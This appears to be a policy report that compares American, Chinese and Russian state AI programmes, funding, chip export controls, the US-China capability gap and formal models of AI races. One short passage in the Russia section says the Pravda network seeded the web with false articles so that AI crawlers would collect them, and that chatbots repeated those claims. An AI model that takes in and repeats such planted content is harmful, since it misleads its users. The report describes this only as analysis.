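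The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) proposes cutting the department's Office of Science by $1.11 billion, to $7.14 billion. It also requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis and support several AI supercomputers. AIP reports that the $1.2 billion would come from funds that Congress had set aside for hydrogen projects, although the similar sums make the request look like a transfer from researchers to machines. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil has rejected reports that his office is diverting research money to Genesis.

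The request would cut computing research by only about 1 per cent, but biological and environmental research by 54 per cent, from $854 million to $396 million. One of the October awards will pay for a fivefold expansion of a database of RNA structures, because models cannot learn about molecules that nobody has measured. Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of a larger research portfolio and not a substitute for other agencies' work. The RNA project supports his argument, since the AI depends on the kind of laboratory work that the administration wants to cut.

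Congress has mostly sided with the laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $8.525 billion for the Office of Science, slightly more than in 2026. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) reported that the committee also backed Genesis but wanted more detail about its costs. IFP reported that the House had signalled it would leave out the $1.2 billion for the new office. The Senate's draft, which did not come out until November, would give the whole department $54.2 billion, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*. The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reported that Congress had passed none of the regular spending bills when the fiscal year began, and that a stopgap law runs out on 11 December. The largest single request for Genesis had therefore still not been approved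 in early December.

### From hypothesis to experiment at Berkeley

The A-Lab, an older project at the department's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, shows what automated science can do and how it can go wrong. It is a room of robots that makes powdered inorganic materials. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues described its first long run in *Nature* in November 2023.

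The Berkeley team drew its hypotheses from a database of quantum-mechanical calculations, which estimate whether a given arrangement of atoms would be stable. It picked 58 compounds that should exist according to these estimates. People decided which kinds of material to look for and set the rules for choosing the compounds.

A model trained on tens of thousands of published recipes then suggested which powders to mix for each target, on the principle that similar materials usually need similar ingredients. A second model suggested the furnace temperature. Robot arms weighed and mixed the powders, put them in furnaces, ground up what came out and placed it in an X-ray machine.

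Every crystal scatters X-rays in its own pattern, so another model compared the powder's pattern with the one predicted for the target. If less than half of the powder was the target compound, an algorithm used the unwanted compounds that had formed to choose a recipe that might avoid them, and the robots tried again. After 17 days the team reported that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 compounds, 35 with recipes learned from old papers and six with recipes the algorithm had corrected.

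Other chemists doubted the result within days. In a 2024 paper, Josh Leeman, Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. The calculations had placed each kind of atom in its own position in the crystal. In real crystals, two similar metals often swap places at random, and the disordered version may be a compound that chemists have known for years. The two versions can look almost the same in a quick X-ray measurement, and the software had identified the samples as the predicted compounds. Ceder's group agreed that a person could have done a more careful analysis, but said it had aimed to show that a laboratory could run by itself.

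The A-Lab ran by itself, and its robots made powders to order. The mistake was in the interpretation, which an expert would normally check. AI has improved a great deal since 2023, and a current model might well catch this error. But the case still matters for Genesis because a government that counts new compounds would have recorded 41 successes where the critics found none. Gil and the physicist Kathryn Moler wrote in 2025 that scientists using AI must produce "verifiable results" and open their data and code to public scrutiny. Critics could catch the A-Lab's error only because its team had published the data instead of keeping the work secret.

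### China: early programmes and many laboratories

China began a national programme more than two years before Genesis. In March 2023 its science ministry and its main funding agency for basic research announced a joint AI for Science effort. They wanted researchers to apply AI to basic problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and astronomy, and to practical work on drugs, genes, crop breeding and new materials.

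The State Council, China's cabinet, went further in August 2025 with its opinions on the "AI+" programme, which put science and technology first among six fields of action. Officials are to build scientific models, upgrade large research facilities with AI and open up high-quality scientific data to speed up major discoveries "from 0 to 1". Trump's order three months later contained nearly the same measures. The Chinese opinions set numerical targets for adopting AI in general but none for discoveries. Neither document includes a budget, and the opinions are less specific than the order about who must do what by when.

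The Communist Party repeated the aim in October 2025, in its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. It called for AI to lead a change in how scientists do research. Xi had made a similar request to the Politburo that April. A phrase that appears in a leader's speech, a cabinet document and the party's guidance for the five-year plan matters in China because lower-level officials need such phrases to justify their own projects, but it doesn't show how much anyone has spent.

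China already has several working systems. In July 2025 the Chinese Academy of Sciences released ScienceOne, a foundation model for research, along with agents that read papers and choose scientific software. The same month the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released Intern-S1. It made the model by further training an existing general model on text that was about half scientific. Anyone, including American scientists, may download Intern-S1.

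The AI for Science Institute in Beijing works closely with the developers of Deep Potential, software that learns the forces between atoms from quantum calculations and then approximates those calculations thousands of times faster. In 2020 a team of Chinese and American researchers used it to simulate more than 100 million atoms and won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. They ran the simulation at Oak Ridge, one of the Department of Energy laboratories that now carry out Genesis, though such a collaboration would be much harder to arrange today.

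The best-known Chinese experiment took place at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei. Its researchers wanted to know whether settlers on Mars could use local rock to make a catalyst for producing oxygen, and in 2023 they gave five Martian meteorites to a robot chemist. The robot analysed and dissolved the rock. Its software calculated that the metals in it could be mixed in more than three million ways, too many to test. The software therefore learned from about 30,000 simulations and 243 real experiments, predicted the best mixture, and had the robot make and test it. The catalyst worked for more than six days. According to the researchers, nobody intervened while the robot turned the raw rock into a catalyst, though people had chosen the problem and built everything the robot used.

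This result is more certain than the A-Lab's because the robot could directly measure whether the catalyst produced oxygen. It is also less important, since chemists on Earth have catalysts that waste less energy and there is no urgent need for one made of Martian rock. The experiment is good evidence that China can automate a whole cycle of research, but we can't infer much from it about whether automation has made Chinese science as a whole more productive.

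### Russia: instructions and a few good results

Russia's plans are the least developed. In a speech in November 2026, for example, Putin called for digital design bureaux and laboratories. In the Soviet system, a design bureau developed a particular aircraft, missile or engine. A digital one would presumably let AI generate designs and test them in simulation before anyone built a prototype. But the idea was a small part of the speech, and TASS left the bureaux out of its long list of his main points. Science appears in that list only in a remark that sovereign models will strengthen the country's "technological, industrial, and scientific potential".

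His September instruction on scientists' access to Russian AI is more concrete because it sets a deadline of 1 March 2027, but only for a report. Scientists may wait much longer for the access itself. American researchers can already choose a model on the Genesis platform and start work. The instruction suggests that many Russian researchers lack comparable access, at least to domestic models. Expert reported that a presidential commission will prepare the new national strategy, which is to run until 2036, and a plan to carry it out, so the laboratories may still get a budget and a timetable.

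Individual Russian groups have done better than the plans suggest. In 2025, chemists at the Zelinsky Institute in Moscow reported that they had trained software to search eight terabytes of the institute's old mass spectrometry data, which record the weights of the molecules in a sample. Chemists usually check such data only for the product they expect. Here, people proposed other molecules that might be present, and the AI looked for them in the records of thousands of old experiments. The search found reactions that had taken place years earlier without anyone noticing. The method needs neither a robot nor a huge number of chips, so it suits a country under export controls.

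Some researchers trained in Russia work on automating science abroad. Daniil Boiko, who co-wrote the paper, was by then also working at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where he had helped create Coscientist, a system that used OpenAI's GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions and have laboratory equipment carry them out.

### Science and weapons under one roof

Genesis is meant to serve national security as well as science, and Trump put "Security" in its platform's name. The Department of Energy is responsible for America's nuclear warheads as well as its particle accelerators. According to the House Science Committee, the department requested $53.91 billion for 2027, including $32.80 billion for its nuclear weapons agency. It requested less than a quarter as much for its Office of Science.

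The department has its computers partly because of nuclear weapons. The United States stopped testing warheads in 1992, and since then it has relied heavily on simulation to check that old ones still work. When the department announced Genesis, it promised AI for the "safety and reliability" of the stockpile and faster development of materials for defence. The plans have since gone beyond maintenance. In one of the challenges announced in July 2026, the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency will use AI agents and simulation to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapons components, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The agency will also work on classified AI, Jamison reported in *The Genesis Mission* (2026).

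Most of the public awards look civilian, however. Universities lead the majority of the 297 projects, and none of the 12 large ones chosen in October is openly about weapons. They cover subjects such as fusion, geothermal energy, enzymes and the theory of fundamental particles. A few also have obvious military uses. Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory, will use AI to design chips that survive radiation, which space probes and missiles both need. Of the $265 million that IFP traces to the 2025 budget law, 43 per cent went to the nuclear weapons agency. This share is the best public clue to how Genesis is split between civilian and military work, but it covers only one source of money and leaves out the Pentagon.

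Military politics can also affect civilian research. Anthropic was among the first industrial partners of the Genesis Mission. After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Department of Energy began to review all its uses of the company's technology, and by March 2026 Anthropic was no longer on the mission's list of partners, FedScoop reported.

Civilian and military research also overlap in China. In May 2024 the American government put the University of Science and Technology of China, the home of the robot chemist, on its export blacklist because of quantum research with possible military uses. Putin's design bureaux would also do both civilian and military work, since Soviet ones built airliners as well as bombers.

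Genesis is a real scientific programme that also includes weapons work. Its statements and awards are evidence that science is an American aim, and its platform is in early use. But science is a lower priority than the speeches imply, judging by the administration's proposal to pay for computers while cutting the research that would use them.

### Comparing the money

MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the Pentagon's 2027 request includes $46 billion, through a proposed reconciliation bill, for AI infrastructure that the government would own. That is 38 times the request for the office that would run Genesis.

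In the table, "unknown" means that no reliable public total separates AI from everything else.

| Country | Use | Public figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Military | $53.6 billion for drones and autonomy and $46 billion for AI infrastructure, fiscal year 2027 | Requested |
| United States | Military | $225.9 million for the Pentagon's main drone office, fiscal year 2026 | Appropriated; other military AI unknown |
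| United States | Surveillance | About $6 billion for border technology, including towers and sensors, 2025 | Appropriated; AI share unknown |
| United States | Science | $1.2 billion for the office that runs Genesis, fiscal year 2027 | Requested |
| United States | Science | $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency, 2025 | Appropriated |
| China | Military | Over $1.6 billion a year, based on contracts from 2020 | Estimated |
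| China | Surveillance | 1.24 trillion yuan for all domestic security, 2017 | Estimated; AI share unknown |
| China | Science | About 3.6 trillion yuan for all research and development, public and private, 2024 | Official total; AI share unknown |
| Russia | Military | None | Unknown |
| Russia | Surveillance | 2.27 billion roubles (about $29 million) for filtering internet traffic | Planned; total unknown |
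| Russia | Science | None | Unknown |

For 2027, the US administration requested about 45 times as much for drones and autonomy as for the new AI and quantum office. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the drone request covers whole aircraft and other parts of the government also fund AI in science. But even if all $5 billion of the agencies' Genesis commitments were new money for a single year, the drone request would be more than ten times larger. Congress has resisted both requests, which has narrowed the gap. The Senate's draft defence bill includes an extra $3 billion for the main drone office, more than the House committee offered but still far below the request.

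The American surveillance figure can't be ranked against the other two because nobody has separated spending on AI from spending on the towers. The table also can't show which country spends the most on automated science, because China's total covers every laboratory and company in the country, whether or not they use AI, and there is no figure for Russia. Counting private spending would also change the comparison. Google DeepMind's spending on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, would not appear in any of these rows.

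## Is any of the three governments trying to build AGI first?

No public evidence shows any of the three governments running its own programme to build AGI first. The American government helps companies that are openly trying to build it. China's government cares most about spreading AI through the economy, although some of its advisers, city governments and laboratories want AGI. Russia doesn't have the means to compete.

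To prove that a state AGI programme exists, an outsider would need to find an AGI goal in a text that binds officials, government money for training frontier models (not just for access to finished ones), and state direction of the laboratories, for example over what they train. The Manhattan Project met all three conditions for the atomic bomb. A government could keep an AGI goal secret, but it would struggle to hide the rest, because a frontier data centre can use as much electricity as a city and well-known researchers would disappear from their companies.

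### The United States: private money and public help

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which most researchers would call superintelligence. The commissioners wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI and data-centre companies. Critics such as the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered little evidence that China had such a programme.

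Congress did not create a Manhattan Project for AGI. In January 2025 Trump instead hosted the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion, mostly private money, in American data centres. That July the Department of Energy chose four of its own sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge, where the original Manhattan Project enriched uranium. The Genesis Mission was presented as comparable to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is scientific discovery.

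The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, sounds most like what the commission wanted, but it is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and will not work as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Its other leaders run consumer protection, Pentagon technology and the federal personnel office. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that it will review how companies report breaches and hacks, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it will also consult religious groups. Clayton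 told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", but nothing known about the task force suggests that it can build AI itself.

The money comes overwhelmingly from private companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or about $35 billion in today's money, so the four companies planned to spend roughly 20 times as much in a single year. Not all of it is for AGI, or even for AI, since it also covers things like ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's parcel deliveries. But no federal programme for training general models is nearly as large.

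The best evidence that the US government is trying to build AGI first is the Pentagon's request for $46 billion of government-owned AI infrastructure, enough for several frontier data centres. If Congress approved the money and the Pentagon used the machines to train its own general models, the United States would have something close to a state AGI programme. If the Pentagon used them to run models licensed from companies, it would be a very large customer. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of AI models, the June 2026 national security memorandum on AI deals with deployment within government, which fits the second possibility better.

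The state doesn't direct the laboratories either. Hegseth's fight with Anthropic was about how the military could use a finished model, not what the company should train next. Washington mostly helps the laboratories by providing land, speeding up permits and imposing few rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes the lack of rules to the race itself. Politicians of both parties describe AI as a contest with China, then remove or avoid restraints that might slow American companies. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, argued that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

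This arrangement can still produce a race to AGI. AGI has been OpenAI's stated mission for years, and a government that gives such companies what they ask for helps them pursue it, whether or not it shares that goal. To stop them, Trump would have to find a legal power over several private firms or persuade them, whereas a president running a Manhattan Project could end it with an order.

### China: adoption targets and AGI ambitions

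China's main AI policy, the State Council's AI Plus opinions, aims to spread the use of AI across science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The opinions also call for better models, more compute and more open-source software, but they set no goal or date for AGI. Officials want new kinds of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are vague because the opinions don't define who has to be using what, so a ministry could reach 90 per cent without changing much by counting every new phone with an AI assistant. By 2035 China is supposed to have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society".

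Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued in August 2025 that Chinese companies and officials were concentrating on applying existing AI while Silicon Valley fixated on AGI. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a study of how governments imagine AI, similarly says that Chinese policy treats AI as an indispensable tool for economic modernisation and social stability. On this view, the two countries are barely in a race to AGI, because only the United States is pursuing it.

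William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET have argued in several studies that China takes AGI seriously and pursues it by more routes than American companies do, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns by acting in the physical world. They think Wuhan, where state institutes and companies are trying to build AI into city life, could help China develop AGI.

Official Chinese texts give some support to the view that China is pursuing AGI, but their wording is ambiguous. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which most translators rendered as AGI. The following month Beijing's city government issued measures to promote it. The phrase can equally mean general-purpose AI, of which ChatGPT was then the best-known example, so it would be risky to infer a national AGI programme from the phrase alone. The city's measures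 dealt mostly with compute, training data and uses for large language models.

China also had a proposal like the American commission's. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who directs the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed that China treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era programme that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. He made the proposal as a member of the national political advisory body. The Chinese government has not announced such a programme.

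The Chinese laboratories are less ambiguous about pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, went further in September 2025 and called AGI a starting point on the way to superintelligence. His company had promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, far less than any of the four American companies planned to spend over a similar period.

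Some state money does reach frontier developers. In March 2025 city-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu agreed to put a total of about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into Zhipu, which also says it is working towards AGI. Larger sums go to semiconductors and to the AI industry as a whole. The third round of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan. The government has also planned a network of data-centre hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power. All of this would help an AGI project, but it would also help a country that only wanted AI in its factories.

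Beijing's handling of American chips is better evidence of its aims than its plans are. By late 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters. The H200 is a generation old but can train frontier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train its Grok 4 model in 2025. By a rough calculation, 600,000 H200s could do the same number in under a month if they could work as one cluster at 40 per cent of their rated speed. Beijing could have let the chips in but left most of them in warehouses, because it wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

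A government determined to reach AGI first, and expecting it soon, would probably not have done that. The Financial Times reported a similar choice in August 2025. Officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed and the model came out late. In both cases the state directed laboratories towards independence, which slowed them down.

Beijing may expect a long race, in which owning the whole supply chain matters more than avoiding a year's delay. Its 2017 national AI plan already set 2030 as the date for world leadership in AI and, according to the policy table in *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), referred to using "the first-mover advantage". The diffusion view seems right about present policy, but Hannas and Chang are probably right that Chinese leaders would not want to be left out if AGI looked close. The funds and data centres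 would let them change course quickly.

### Russia: a strategy without the machines

Russia has one of the more explicit texts on AGI. Its national AI strategy, which Putin signed in 2019, discusses creating "universal (strong)" AI that could think and solve varied tasks as a person does. It calls this a complex scientific problem and sets no date for solving it. Putin's proposed update, which would run to 2036, is mostly about adoption and independence.

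Russia's computing target shows how far away an AGI project would be. When Putin revised the strategy in 2024, officials aimed to raise the combined power of Russian supercomputers for AI from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. About 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips can reach that speed in the low-precision arithmetic that developers use to train AI. If the officials meant the more exact arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, the target would take at least 15,000. Either way, the target is a small fraction of what Chinese companies alone had waiting in Hong Kong.

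Sputnik reported that in his November speech Putin asked for data centres, stronger power grids, better cooling, and large and small nuclear plants to supply AI, but he gave no figures for compute or money. A nuclear plant takes most of a decade to build, and more electricity would not solve the shortage of chips.

Russia's sovereign models also depend on other countries. Yandex, the country's main search company, said in 2025 that it had started training its best model from the weights of Qwen, which Alibaba publishes for free. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run or modify the model.) This is a sensible way to get a good Russian-speaking model cheaply, but it means that much of Russia's progress comes from Chinese laboratories. A country in that position can stay fairly close to the frontier with no prospect of reaching it first.

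Russia can still make trouble for those ahead of it. State-linked hackers already use American models against Ukrainian and European targets, and could try to steal an unreleased one. Pro-Russian groups also try to influence models they don't own. The Pravda network, a group of websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read them, but AI developers' web crawlers could collect them. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, found in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims a third of the time. European academics later put the figure at about 5 per cent, and thought it happened mainly on obscure questions where chatbots had no better source. If they are right, this kind of interference has little effect, though it also costs little money.

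Putin responds by pointing to skill and adoption. He said in November that Russian researchers are among the world's most cited in AI, and he expects AI agents to take part in business and public life on a scale that amounts to an "agent economy". Skill without compute is a poor route to AGI, at least with current methods, though several good specialists with a free Chinese model can do a lot for a bank or a drone factory. Russia ranked only 31st of 83 countries in Tortoise Media's Global AI Index for 2024, even though the index counted talent and adoption as well as infrastructure.

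### How far ahead is the United States?

Trump claims the United States leads China by at least a year, but most measurements show a smaller lead. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the delay averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

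Other figures measure the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put this gap at four to eight months. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the same comparison from January 2026. These figures don't measure the gap between the United States and China, because some American companies publish open models and some Chinese companies keep theirs closed. People often quote them as if they did, because many of the best open models are Chinese.

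The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 158 in May. A Chinese model that scores 150 in May is four months behind if we count back to the American model it matches. But Epoch AI finds that the best score rises by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Both answers are correct, but the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends, because scores jump with each release.

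Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the top American and Chinese models only 2.7 per cent apart, as Caixin Global (2026) reported. That percentage can't be converted into months, because when the best models all score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can correspond to a long delay.

All of these estimates cover released models. American companies test their best models privately for weeks or months, so Trump could be right about unreleased models even if he is wrong about released ones, though Chinese laboratories have unreleased models too. A lead of seven or eight months still seems the best estimate for released models, and the four-month figure for open models is slight evidence that the lead may have narrowed in 2026.

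The gap in compute is much wider. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 33 times as much computation to train as Qwen3-Max, Alibaba's largest model of 2025, though it admits that its estimates are speculative. Chinese developers keep up partly by using efficient methods and partly by learning from American research and products. American laboratories also accuse them of training on American models' answers. A developer that relies on learning from the leader will find it easier to stay close than to overtake, because once it takes the lead it has nobody ahead to learn from. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported.

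### How the chip controls work

Export controls are the US government's main measure against its rival. They work because so few firms can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands supplies the machines that print the smallest patterns. All three use American technology, so Washington claims the right to license sales even when a chip never enters the United States.

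The rules grade chips by total processing performance, or TPP, which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences for exports to China case by case, rather than presume refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, whose TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit. Officials seem to have set the limits with particular products in mind. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the conditions. A company may send China no more than half as many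 of a given chip as it has shipped to American customers, it must show that the exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. The government also charges a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States.

The department had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips by May, only about a quarter of the 3.4 million or more that companies had asked to sell, according to Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). No H200s had arrived by mid-May, partly because Beijing had told buyers to hold back, Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. It stopped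 shipping them in November without explaining why.

Chinese companies could also get compute by renting it abroad. The analyst Dylan Patel said in *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 ChinaTalk podcast, that TikTok's owner ByteDance was a top customer of several American cloud providers, and that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres, many of them for Chinese firms. The export rules barely applied to these deals because no chips were exported to China.

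The Commerce Department moved to close this route on 16 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That equals about 750 H100s or H200s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. The rule also covers Russia and about 20 other countries. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. Systems that only recommend videos or products are exempt, which should spare some of ByteDance's ordinary business.

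The rule may not survive in court. The department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law to cover such rentals, which Congress has not passed, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unusually, the department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. This fits the split between the commerce and treasury secretaries over selling chips to China.

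### Do the controls slow China or speed up its chips?

People who favour strict controls can cite DeepSeek's founder, who said in 2024 that the chip embargo was his company's problem and that money never had been. The 33-fold difference in training compute also supports their case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times, though he was defending his own government's policy.

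The opposing argument is that export controls create the competitor they are meant to prevent. Before the controls tightened, Nvidia had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced AI chips. By May 2026 Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that its share had effectively fallen to zero. Chinese buyers who could not rely on Nvidia had to help Huawei improve. Trump made a similar argument in November, telling reporters that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ. His officials hoped that selling the H200 but withholding newer chips would slow China's push for independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

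In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for effects on software by counting how often developers copied language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, usually a first step towards modifying them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute. These results are consistent with the controls having pushed China towards open, efficient models. But the difference is only about one extra copy per project every eight weeks, and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to publish their models anyway. Jin and colleagues don't claim to prove that the controls were the cause.

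The H200 affair weakened the case for selling AI chips to China. Exports can keep China dependent only if it buys them, and it had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Critics of the controls can plausibly answer that Beijing refused because years of restrictions had taught it not to rely on American suppliers. But China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, so it would have wanted its own industry anyway.

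The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Controls can reduce the compute available to Chinese laboratories this year and still leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. Someone who expects AGI within a few years should care mostly about the lost compute, while the stronger chip industry should matter more to someone who expects AGI in 20 years or never. The American government has not said which it expects.

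## How does the intended use change the incentive to race?

How much risk a government should accept to be first in AI depends on what it wants AI for. It has a strong reason to race if it would miss out on most of what it wants by coming second, and a weak one if it would get much the same benefits a year or two later. Researchers have studied this choice with simple mathematical models, which make it easier to see which assumptions an argument for racing depends on, though they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

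### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works equals the winner's safety level, so if the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

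A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. If μ is close to zero, the team that takes the most risk wins, and no team takes any precautions.

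Knowing more about the competition can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the paper's formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance rises to 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42 per cent if each knows both.

A team that knows nothing about the teams' capabilities thinks it has an even chance of winning, so an unsafe AI would probably hurt it as much as the extra speed would help. But a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners on safety, because it will rarely win and the danger of its own AI matters only if it does. When everyone's capability is public, close races are the dangerous ones. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a team that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy (an enmity of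 1) chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

If enmity falls to 0.5, the two higher risks drop to 19 and 23 per cent. If a third team joins and enmity stays at 1, the three risks become 33, 50 and 53 per cent. But the third team in the model is on average as capable as the others, so Russia doesn't necessarily add this much danger to the rivalry between the United States and China.

### What states know about each other

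In this model the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness. Even a small lead almost guarantees victory in a decisive race, while a team that is well behind still has a fair chance in an indecisive one.

Greater decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous because cutting corners improves a state's odds more. The early history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the estimates were much firmer and the American government was spending heavily. It later went ahead with the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared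 that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Keeping capabilities secret is safer than making them public only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise openness is safer, mostly because a state that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

For example, in 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, also in 1957, the Americans sped up their delayed satellite programme and launched a satellite four months later. This time they were reacting to public proof that the two countries were close in space technology, rather than to a belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Emery-Xu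 and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

The AI rivalry between the United States and China is unusually public, since outsiders can test both countries' released models and Chinese laboratories publish many of theirs. The gap between the two countries is also small, at seven or eight months on most measures. This combination of openness and a small gap is dangerous if the race is decisive, but otherwise the openness probably makes everyone safer.

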